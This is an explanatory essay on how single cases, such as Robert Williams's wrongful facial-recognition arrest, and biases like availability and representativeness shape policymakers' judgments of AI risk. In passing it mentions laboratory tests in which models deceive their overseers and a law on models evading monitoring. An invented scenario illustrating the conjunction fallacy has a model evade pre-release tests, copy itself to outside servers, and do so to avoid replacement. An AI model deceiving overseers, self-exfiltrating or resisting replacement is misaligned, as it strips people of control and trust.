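# How the choice of case studies shapes policymakers' view of AI risk

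## What a single example can and cannot show

Legislators and their staff, ministers, and officials in ministries and agencies learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through examples. They hear about a man whom police jailed because software mistook his face for someone else's, a chatbot user who died, or a laboratory test in which a model deceived its testers. An illustrative case is a single event, test, scenario or historical episode that someone uses to make a general claim about AI risk concrete. Few policymakers will ever see more than a handful of these cases, which may leave them more or less confident in their beliefs about AI risk than the evidence warrants.

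"AI risk" covers a wide range of harms, from a biased decision about one person to a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act includes deaths, breakdowns of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights in its definition of a "serious incident". An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The term "AI" is also broad, covering both spam filters and systems that their makers think may one day match human intelligence. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that this breadth is why people who debate AI policy often talk past one another. A case involving one kind of harm or system is usually poor evidence about another. For example, a wrongful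 arrest has almost no bearing on whether a future model could escape human control.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security cameras never caught his face clearly, though a salesperson had talked with him for about 25 seconds. Five months later, a detective requested a facial recognition search using a still from the footage. In such a search, software compares an image with a database of photographs and ranks the closest matches. The Michigan State Police ran the search and sent back only one name, Robert Williams, a Black man. The software had matched the still to his expired driver's licence photo, but his current photo, also on file, had not come up as a likely match. The report gave no confidence score, and it carried a prominent warning that the result was only an investigative lead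 and not grounds for arrest.

A second detective tried to arrange a photo lineup. When nobody who had been in the store took part, he turned to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the same footage. Another officer told her beforehand that facial recognition had produced a match. She compared six photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams. In his warrant request, the detective cited a facial recognition "hit" and a lineup identification, but left out that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the image was blurry and that the matching photo was out of date. A sergeant from the timekeeping office approved the request because no supervisor in the detective's chain of command was in. On 9 January 2020, police handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later.

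These details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams. They are one side's allegations, not a court's findings, though the police chief at the time called the detective's work "sloppy" and the prosecutor apologised, as PBS reported. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The other terms, listed in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, were independent evidence before any arrest, training for officers, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police had used facial recognition to get a warrant.

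Robert Williams's case was the first of its kind to be publicly reported in the United States, and advocates quickly took it to lawmakers. When members of Congress introduced a bill in 2020 to halt federal use and funding of facial recognition, the ACLU (2020) tied the bill to Williams's story in a statement that day. A year later, in *Testimony of Robert Williams*, Williams (2021) told a House subcommittee that he had never expected to become a "cautionary tale" and asked Congress to stop police from using the technology. Coda Story noted that Congress had set no such limit by then. In January 2024, Medill (2024) opened its report on a Senate hearing about AI in criminal investigations with his story.

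### Possibility, mechanism and frequency

An example can prove that a harm is possible, show how it comes about, or suggest how common or large it is.

One case is enough to show that something can happen. Williams told Congress that before his arrest he had believed the usual assurance that police use facial recognition software only to narrow down a group of suspects. His arrest refutes the claim that officers always check a match properly before acting on it, however many other matches are correct.

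The case is nearly as good at showing how the wrongful arrest happened, because the lawsuit produced a dated account of each step. A dispute in California shows why those steps matter a great deal in choosing a remedy. In 2024 Assemblymember Phil Ting proposed a bill to forbid police from making a search or an arrest based on a facial recognition match alone. According to The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024), Ting argued that the rule would prevent wrongful arrests like those in Detroit. Williams replied that Detroit police had done exactly what the bill required, since they had a lineup as well as a match, and that the match had "poisoned the investigation". The central question is whether a lineup counts as corroboration when the match determined whose photo went into it. Williams has the stronger argument, at least on the facts of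 his own arrest, and his settlement with Detroit addresses that step. BridgeDetroit reports that police there may no longer run a lineup based on a match alone. Someone who knew only that facial recognition had led to an innocent man's arrest could not have chosen between the two rules.

One case cannot rank the causes. A better image might have prevented Williams's arrest, as might an honest warrant request or a phone call about where he had been that day. The Markup describes two other cases that help, those of Michael Oliver in Detroit and Alonzo Sawyer near Baltimore, whom police arrested despite instructions to treat a match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to go ahead in which a Kentucky man jailed by police in 2024 makes a similar allegation. When the same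 safeguard fails in several police departments, it is hard to blame one careless detective.

The case alone also cannot support the claim about race that people use it to make, because one misidentified Black man is consistent with software that errs equally often for everyone. The evidence of a disparity comes from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the complaint cites. False matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European faces, with rates differing by up to a factor of 100 between countries. The tests used high-quality photographs and no surveillance footage, so they do not measure the risk of arrest.

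The case is almost useless for estimating how often such harms occur. Calculating a rate requires a count of harms and a count of exposure, meaning the number of uses, people or hours in which the harm could have occurred. There were 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States as of June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Only partial data exist on exposure. Clearview AI, one of several vendors, put the number of police searches on its system at 2 million by mid-2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Together these counts give about one wrongful arrest per 133,000 searches, but this reassuring figure means very little because the arrests include only known cases, some involve other vendors' software, and the two counts cover different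 years.

Detroit's rate of wrongful arrests per search may be far higher than the national figure. The city's police made 115 facial recognition searches in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and BridgeDetroit counts three misidentifications that led to lawsuits. If the total since 2017 were 1,000 searches, which is a guess, the three known wrongful arrests would be one in about 330, some 400 times the national figure.

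Better records would show how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests, but most US police departments don't have to report when they use it and few keep track, as Fortune (2025) reported. Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they had no data on how many searches had led to an arrest. They had finished the audit by spring 2026 but could not immediately supply a summary of it. Williams learned why the police had picked him only because an officer let it slip. In 2021, supporters of the technology called his arrest an isolated mistake, while he told Congress that there were undoubtedly many more like it. His case alone could not show who was right. Later arrests have shown that the mistake was not isolated, but they still don't establish a rate. Williams's case also can't show how much harm a wrongful arrest usually does. Sawyer spent nine days in jail, and Njeer Parks of New Jersey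 spent nearly a year fighting the charges against him.

### Four kinds of case

The Williams arrest is an incident, meaning an event outside the laboratory in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents are useful because everything in them was real, including the overstretched institutions and the people who ignored a warning in red ink. But the record is weak because people reconstruct the events afterwards, often for a lawsuit or a news story, and nobody can rerun them with one thing changed.

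A laboratory demonstration is a behaviour or capability that researchers produced in a test they designed. They might give a model a goal and a reason to hide something from its overseers, then record whether it does so. They can repeat the test, change one condition at a time and count how often the behaviour appears. But that count applies only to the conditions they chose, often because those conditions seemed likely to produce the behaviour. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, separates deception in such tests from deception elsewhere. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a duty to report only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

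A hypothetical scenario describes events that nobody has observed. Williams gave one in his testimony after describing his arrest, when he worried that a camera might record his daughters at a protest and police would then turn up at their door. His account of the arrest is evidence that something happened, but listeners have to judge the protest scenario as an argument, by whether each step is plausible. Scenarios can still be useful, since there may be little else to go on for harms that have not yet occurred.

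A historical analogy uses an earlier episode as a guide to the present one, and Boine traces an influential example. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme in 1957. Talk of an AI cold war followed, and Boine thinks it made export controls feel natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. Yet China's 2017 AI plan never mentioned the United States, and Canada had published a national strategy some months earlier. Boine relies on a sequence of documents, which are better evidence that people used the comparison than that it drove policy. An analogy is useful evidence about AI only to the extent that the two situations are alike in whatever produced the earlier outcome, and people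 usually disagree about whether they are.

### Near misses and staged tests

A near miss is an event in which an AI system nearly caused harm but a check, or luck, prevented it. Definitions differ on whether this counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, define incidents by harm that has occurred.

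Facial recognition shows what the narrower definition loses. A trial in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts, and a person reviewed each alert, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a page from a company that sells such software. If the reviewers stopped all nine before anyone came to harm, a database of realised harms would have nothing to record. The software's error may have been much the same as in Detroit; the difference lay in what people did next. A policymaker who hears only about realised harms therefore never hears about the check that worked. The trial also comes with a measure of exposure, which the Williams case lacks: roughly one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces. (That is not the share of alerts that were wrong, which would require the number of correct ones as well.)

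Some cases are also hard to classify as either a test or an event. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face the site's automatic cropping would keep. Both times it kept McConnell's. The post spread around the world, other users tried the same thing with their own pictures, and Twitter gave up automatic cropping. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, treats the episode as an AI incident, and in one respect it was, because the same algorithm was cropping ordinary users' photographs every day. But the user had staged the images to provoke the result. As evidence, they resemble a less rigorous laboratory demonstration. They show that the algorithm could crop out a Black man's face twice in a row, but not how often it did so or why. Such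 a case is best judged by how the behaviour came about, whatever it was later called.

### Who supplies the cases

Policymakers seldom find their own examples. In the California dispute, wrongly arrested men and a lawyer for one of them described what had gone wrong, and journalists spread their accounts. The state's police chiefs responded with cases in which they said facial recognition had helped identify the guilty, including a shooting at a Maryland newspaper and a rape in New York. A trade association for the security industry supported the bill. Researchers had supplied the accuracy tests, and companies such as Clearview release the usage figures that suit them.

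A one-sided selection of true cases can leave a policymaker badly wrong about how common a harm is, because people tend to judge frequency by the instances that come to mind. Fact-checking would expose an invented case but not this bias, since each case is accurate.

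## Availability: judging frequency by what comes to mind

Availability is the psychological term for judging how common or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability*. They thought the habit usually serves people well, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads them when something other than frequency makes an instance easy to recall.

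In one of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as the senator William Fulbright. In the other lists, the men were the famous ones. People asked to write down the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people were asked whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A policymaker who hears only the cases that someone has selected is in a worse position than these people, who had at least heard the whole list.

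Another of the studies asked about the letters K, L, N, R and V, which each appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. But words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the five letters. In 2016 a large replication project repeated this study with about 2,900 people and found the same bias, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The result for names looks weaker, because fame had a much smaller effect in two similar experiments with 195 Canadian undergraduates.

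### Judging causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to compare pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members picked strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

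Participants usually picked the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other. But the League members, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues considered some of the best-informed citizens in town, made many of the same mistakes as the students. In a further experiment, people who had been told about the biases and asked to avoid them could not. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that dramatic deaths seem more common than they are partly because newspapers report them so much more often.

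This became a textbook example of news coverage distorting people's sense of risk, but it has not replicated well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the American data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland on the same causes of death. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's estimates showed the same exaggeration only in the original American data, and the three datasets together favoured the view that drama made no difference to the estimates. In all three countries, the estimates did follow the number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. On Pachur's account, people judge from remembered instances, but they rely on cases from their own lives and discount those from the media.

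The three samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared rankings, which can hide finer distortions. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because most adults know someone who has had a stroke or a car accident, whereas hardly any legislator will know someone whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators do know many people who use chatbots without obvious harm, and if Pachur is right, that everyday experience may count for more than a news story about a chatbot death. The data on causes of death offer little guidance about people who know no one affected by a given risk, and who may have only cases from the news or a hearing to go on.

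### The feeling of ease and the content of recall

The early experiments left it unclear what biases the judgment. Someone who remembers twelve famous women and eight obscure men might conclude that there were more women because their names came to mind easily, or just because more of them did. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed an experiment in which these two explanations predicted opposite results. They asked 40 students at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Twelve examples are more evidence than six, but most people struggle to think of more than ten.

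Students who described six occasions when they had been assertive rated their own assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10 on average, while those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. The pattern reversed for unassertive behaviour, with students who described twelve occasions rating themselves as more assertive than those who described six. Apparently the students took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that the behaviour was not typical of them. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it in a second experiment with 158 students.

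Hundreds of studies have since used this method. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 of them and found a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease explained between a third and a half. They also estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had inflated the effect by up to a third. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed the same data, giving large studies more weight than small ones, and found an effect close to zero. Direct replications have also failed to reproduce the original finding, one in a national sample of 1,323 people and another with 661 people, reported by Groncki and colleagues (2021) in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*.

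Two large direct replications should count for more than many small studies, so how easily examples come to mind probably has little effect on how people rate their own assertiveness, since they already have settled views about it. Replication Index allows that ease of recall might matter more where people have little stable information, as when they judge how expensive a shop is. AI risk may be such a subject for many policymakers.

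Even if the doubts about ease are right and people simply go by which instances they recall, a lopsided set of remembered cases will still produce a lopsided estimate. Schwarz and colleagues quote the psychologist Shelley Taylor's objection that this would make availability rather trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind". It may be trivial as a theory of the mind, but it still means that whoever picks the witnesses for a hearing has a good deal of influence over policymakers' estimates.

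### Why a story outlasts a number

Policymakers often vote or draft rules weeks after they hear the evidence, so what they still remember by then matters. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence. They told 984 people online about three imaginary products with customer reviews. For each product, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a $30 prize. Before learning anything, they had reason to answer 50 percent.

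For one product, people then saw a statistic, such as 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews being positive. For another, they saw a story, one randomly selected review with a few sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant and vows never to return. For the third product, they saw nothing more. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. Since they received no new information in between, Graeber and colleagues attribute any change to memory.

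| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift in belief, one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who correctly recalled what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) compared the influence of a story and a statistic. The statistic had slightly more influence at first, as it should have, because it covered several reviews and the story only one. A day later, the story had more than twice as much influence as the statistic, and only 7 percent of people could still give the exact statistic.

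Graeber and colleagues explain the gap by similarity and interference. A cue, such as a product's name, tends to bring back memories that resemble it. Interference is the competition between the right memory and others that also resemble the cue. A figure about one product is easy to confuse with a figure about another, while Justin's bad sushi resembles little else in the experiment.

They tested this explanation in several ways. When they raised the number of products from one to three and then to six, which created more competing memories, the gap between stories and statistics grew. When they made the stories more alike, the stories lost their influence faster. When they asked people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic's initial effect was the same but lasted longer. These results fit the explanation well, and they suggest that a policymaker may remember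 one strange case better than several ordinary ones that resemble each other.

Suppose a legislator hears on the same day about Robert Williams and about the government tests that compared false matches across groups. If memory works as it did in this experiment, the legislator will mostly remember Williams, and the test results will probably fade, even though they are the actual evidence of a racial disparity.

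The exact percentages should not be applied to legislators, because the participants were judging imaginary products after one day, while officials have notes, staff and reasons to look things up. Graeber and colleagues, in a column republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, advise presenting statistics close to the moment of decision and adding anecdotes that fit them. What comes to mind also depends on what other people repeat. In an availability cascade, people repeat a belief because it seems plausible, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible. ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026) reports that false claims go on influencing people even after they have been debunked, especially when they are part of an emotional narrative.

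### Vividness and the identified victim

Vividness and availability are different, so a story's vividness does not by itself explain why it works. Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a description is. Availability is how easily people can retrieve something from memory, and even dull things can be available, such as words that begin with K.

The identified-victim effect is the tendency to feel more concern for, or give more help to, one particular person than a larger group described by a number. It concerns how much people care about a harm, which is separate from how common they think it is. Someone could be moved by Williams's arrest and still believe that such arrests are very rare.

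Psychologists have long doubted that vividness alone has much effect on judgment. Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed the experiments of the time and found that vivid language and pictures mostly failed to change people's judgments. Case histories did often outweigh statistics, but they differ from statistics in many ways besides vividness. The results of Graeber and colleagues fit this. Some of their stories had details that were neither favourable nor unfavourable, and 49 percent of people still recalled these correctly, fewer than for the stories in the table but far more than for statistics.

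Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found mixed results. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) found that statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes overall, but that anecdotes had the advantage when people were emotionally engaged, for example when the threat was severe or concerned their own health. Many of the AI cases that reach policymakers involve severe threats, so this exception may matter more for them than the overall result. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) found a very small average correlation, about 0.05. The comparison between stories and statistics also depends on when researchers measure persuasion. In the experiment with product reviews, the immediate answers alone would have suggested that statistics work slightly better.

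*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that tested these ideas directly on AI risk, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. The researchers recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

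Every story raised concern, and the versions with an individual victim raised it more. The difference was statistically significant but small, with a regression coefficient of 0.06. Participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, and in the team's analysis these ratings accounted for most of the difference, while people's sense of control over the risk accounted for almost none. This is limited evidence that vividness raised concern, because the team didn't vary vividness separately from the victim. Readers may have rated a story as more vivid because it already worried them more.

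The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one the team had invented. The others came from news reports. This result shows that a story can rank first for concern without an actual event behind it. It doesn't show that invented stories are more compelling than real ones, because a nerve agent is also more frightening than a deepfake, and the team had no real nerve-agent attack to compare it with.

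The study measured how concerned people were about the harms, not how likely or common they thought the harms were, so it is evidence about vividness and identified victims more than about availability. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers note that they do not necessarily represent the people who make decisions about AI. The researchers also say they are not judging whether more concern would be good.

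### Risks without a memorable case

If people overestimate risks that come to mind easily, they should underestimate risks that don't. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) call this "unavailability bias": when people can't think of a relevant event, they neglect the risk and fail to act. Their paper is mostly about overreaction, but one example involves both mistakes. A presidential commission expected the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to cause less than one case of cancer. A film about a near-catastrophe at a nuclear plant came out the same month. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the reaction to the accident for halting new nuclear construction in the United States for 30 years, and think that pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more damage to health. They give no figures for that damage, and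 rising costs were also hurting nuclear power. But the contrast is useful because deaths from air pollution happen one at a time and usually can't be traced to a particular plant.

They also describe an experiment that suggests how abruptly people can go from neglecting a risk to being alarmed by it. People said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and only $10 when it was 99 percent. When they were asked about avoiding a $20 penalty at the same probabilities, the answers rose from $1 to $18. Once people are thinking about a frightening outcome, they seem to give little weight to its probability. A policymaker might therefore go from ignoring an AI risk to overreacting to it after a single case, without ever having a reasonable estimate of the risk.

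There is less evidence for neglect than for overreaction. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Pachur's results are a reason for caution, since in the later data people did not underestimate undramatic causes of death such as diabetes any more than dramatic ones. But that finding may not apply to many AI harms, because people know which of their friends have diabetes, while even the victims of an AI harm may not know it happened.

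A hiring program might make qualified applicants from one group slightly less likely to get an interview. Over a million applications, thousands of people could miss out on a job as a result. Unlike Williams, who at least knew that he had been arrested, no rejected applicant could tell that the program was responsible. The news would have no story to report, and legislators would know of no case among their friends. Availability and Pachur's rival account therefore both predict that policymakers will neglect such a harm until someone measures it or identifies a victim. The prediction comes from research on other risks, but it seems fairly safe to me.

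The effect of availability is harder to predict for harms that have not yet occurred. If policymakers are like Kates's flood managers, they may treat the worst AI incident so far as the worst that can happen. But Tversky and Kahneman thought that people with no past events to go on imagine how an event might come about, and judge it likely if a compelling scenario comes to mind. They suggested that many people felt nuclear war was more likely after watching a film in which an accident starts one. They had no experiment to support this, but the response to the invented nerve-agent victim is at least consistent with it.

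A harm that has not happened yet can still get policymakers' attention if it is easy to imagine. A nerve-agent attack is easy to picture because it has a culprit, a weapon and a victim. It is much harder to picture thousands of companies and agencies each handing a few more decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer easily take back control of those decisions. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to consider only the simplest scenarios and to have trouble with several changes that affect one another. If they were right, policymakers will tend to neglect slow and complicated harms more than sudden ones, even when neither kind has happened yet.

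Some risks have no known cases because they are very unlikely, so a low estimate for them can be correct. But the lack of cases is good evidence of safety only if there has been a lot of exposure to the risk and someone would have noticed the harm. It is not good evidence for the hiring program, where harm could go unnoticed, or for AI systems that nobody has built yet, since nobody has been exposed to them.

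## Representativeness: judging likelihood by resemblance

Representativeness is the psychological term for judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type. A policymaker who cannot recall a single case of some harm may still feel sure that it is likely, or that it isn't, often because of such a resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people making intuitive predictions rank the possible outcomes by how well each fits their impression of the case. They pay little attention to anything else, including how common each outcome is.

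Unlike availability, which depends on remembered instances, representativeness depends on likeness to a type. For example, a legislator who hears that a local police force is about to buy facial recognition software might expect a wrongful arrest because the force seems a lot like Detroit's.

Resemblance is usually a fair guide to likelihood, because typical things tend to be common, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* how it can fail. Of 105 people they asked, 65 percent said that divorcing more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. When they asked 102 other people which group of actresses was larger, 83 percent chose the Democratic voters. Repeated divorce fits the stereotype because people think it is more common among actresses than among other women, even though few actresses have divorced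 that often. Likewise, an AI system that deceives its makers fits a type that most people know from films, while one that slightly misjudges job applicants fits no familiar type, but this difference is no reason to think that deception happens more often.

### Ignoring the base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group to which a case belongs. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of a man called Tom W., who liked order, wrote mechanically and had little feeling for other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each of them. More than 95 percent thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group, asked to estimate the base rates, guessed that humanities and education had nearly three times as many graduate students. The likelihood rankings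 almost perfectly matched another group's rankings of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field, with a correlation of 0.97. The students ranked the fields this way even though they expected the personality tests behind the sketch to yield a correct prediction only 23 percent of the time.

In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The average answer was 50 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second. If 50 percent was right for a description in the first group, about 84 percent was right for the same description in the second.

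One of the five descriptions, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, contained no clue to his job. Both groups put his chance of being an engineer at 50 percent. With no description, people correctly used the base rate, answering 30 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other, but even an uninformative description led them to ignore it.

The same mistake is easy to make about an AI system. Suppose a benefits agency uses one to detect fraud, and that 1,000 of every 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. (All these figures are invented.)

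| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 15 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds of fraud before the flag are 1 to 99. A fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90 percent against 5 percent), so the odds after the flag are 18 to 99, or about 15 percent. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same system would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, and two thirds of its flags would be correct.

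A minister who hears that the system catches 90 percent of fraud may conclude that a flagged claimant is probably guilty, especially if the claimant looks like the minister's idea of a cheat. That minister will worry too little about the 4,950 honest people under suspicion. Someone who hears only about one honest family that the system flagged can't tell whether 85 percent of the flags are wrong or 5 percent. Both need the base rate of fraud, which neither the accuracy figure nor the story includes.

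### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

Judging by resemblance also leads people to break a simple rule of probability. The probability that A and B both happen, written P(A and B), cannot exceed P(A), because A happens whenever both do. People make the conjunction error when they judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated representativeness with Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second description sounds more like Linda, and 85 percent chose it, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

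Expertise did little to prevent the error. Practising physicians made it 91 percent of the time on average in similar problems about patients' symptoms. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate but more than tripled it.

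Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the forecasters had first thought about how likely a break would be if Russia did invade, and that this much higher probability had raised their estimate of the whole story. A motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and some were given the possibility that he had killed an employee to keep him from talking to the police. They ranked this as more likely than other students ranked the killing without a motive.

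The next scenario, about an advanced AI model, is invented, and so are its percentages. Each percentage is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model that has aims nobody intended | 80% | 80% |
| Tests before release fail to reveal those aims | 70% | 56% |
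| A large company gives the model wide access to its computers | 60% | 34% |
| The model copies itself to servers outside the company | 50% | 17% |
| Nobody shuts down the copies before they do serious damage | 50% | 8% |

The chance that all five steps happen is only about one in 12, but the story feels plausible because each step is at least as likely as not and leads naturally to the next. If a storyteller adds that the model copied itself because it had learned that its developer planned to replace it, the story becomes more coherent but less likely.

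Another explanation for the error is that people roughly average the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how people judge probabilities, cites several experiments in support. The probabilities of the five steps average 62 percent, so a policymaker who judged this way would overestimate the scenario's probability about sevenfold. But averaging can't be the whole explanation. In one of the 1983 experiments, 48 percent of students ranked a combination of two results in a mile race as more likely than either result alone, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

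### Warnings that a case is extreme

In 1980, the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether telling people that a case is unusual stops them generalising from it. They had people read about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about it. Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, describes the woman as abusing the system and reports that the story made people's attitudes to welfare less favourable whether they had heard that she was typical or atypical. The psychologists also found that people generalised from a single prison guard in much the same way.

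Even an atypical case can reasonably change a reader's attitude somewhat, because it can show that a kind of abuse is possible. But readers told that the woman is unlike most recipients should change their minds less than readers told that she is typical. Because the experiment measured attitudes, it also does not show how common readers thought such abuse was.

Other research supports this, at least for warnings that come from someone else. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, reviewed earlier experiments and reported that individual examples still influenced people who knew they were atypical. In their own experiment, on immigration policy with a national sample of white Americans, a news story about a named victim raised support for policies that would help such victims only when the victim was very similar to the reader. When the victim was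 dissimilar, naming someone lowered support compared with the same story about unidentified victims. So an advocate who tells a committee about a person harmed by AI can't be sure whether the story will raise or lower members' support for policies that would help such people.

Some evidence suggests that knowing a case is atypical can make people's predictions from it less extreme. In the three studies of *The least likely of times* (2005), people recalled a past event and then predicted how they would feel about a similar future event. People who were asked to recall any instance chose events just as atypical as people who were asked for an atypical one. Yet only the first group made extreme predictions. The second group had looked for an unusual memory, and presumably had some idea of what a usual one was like.

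A description of the typical case may be what most warnings lack. Readers told that a welfare recipient is atypical still have no picture of a typical one, so they rely on the woman in the story. An official told that a chatbot death is an extreme case is in the same position without some account of ordinary use. This explanation is a guess, since the two sets of studies also differ in other ways. But the welfare result is reason enough not to rely on a disclaimer to correct the impression a case leaves.

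### Objections about wording

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig have argued that much of this research treats misunderstandings of the question as errors in reasoning. "Probability" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" may think of everyone in either group. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer held that stating problems as frequencies, such as 9 people out of 100, rather than as probabilities could make both base-rate neglect and the conjunction error disappear.

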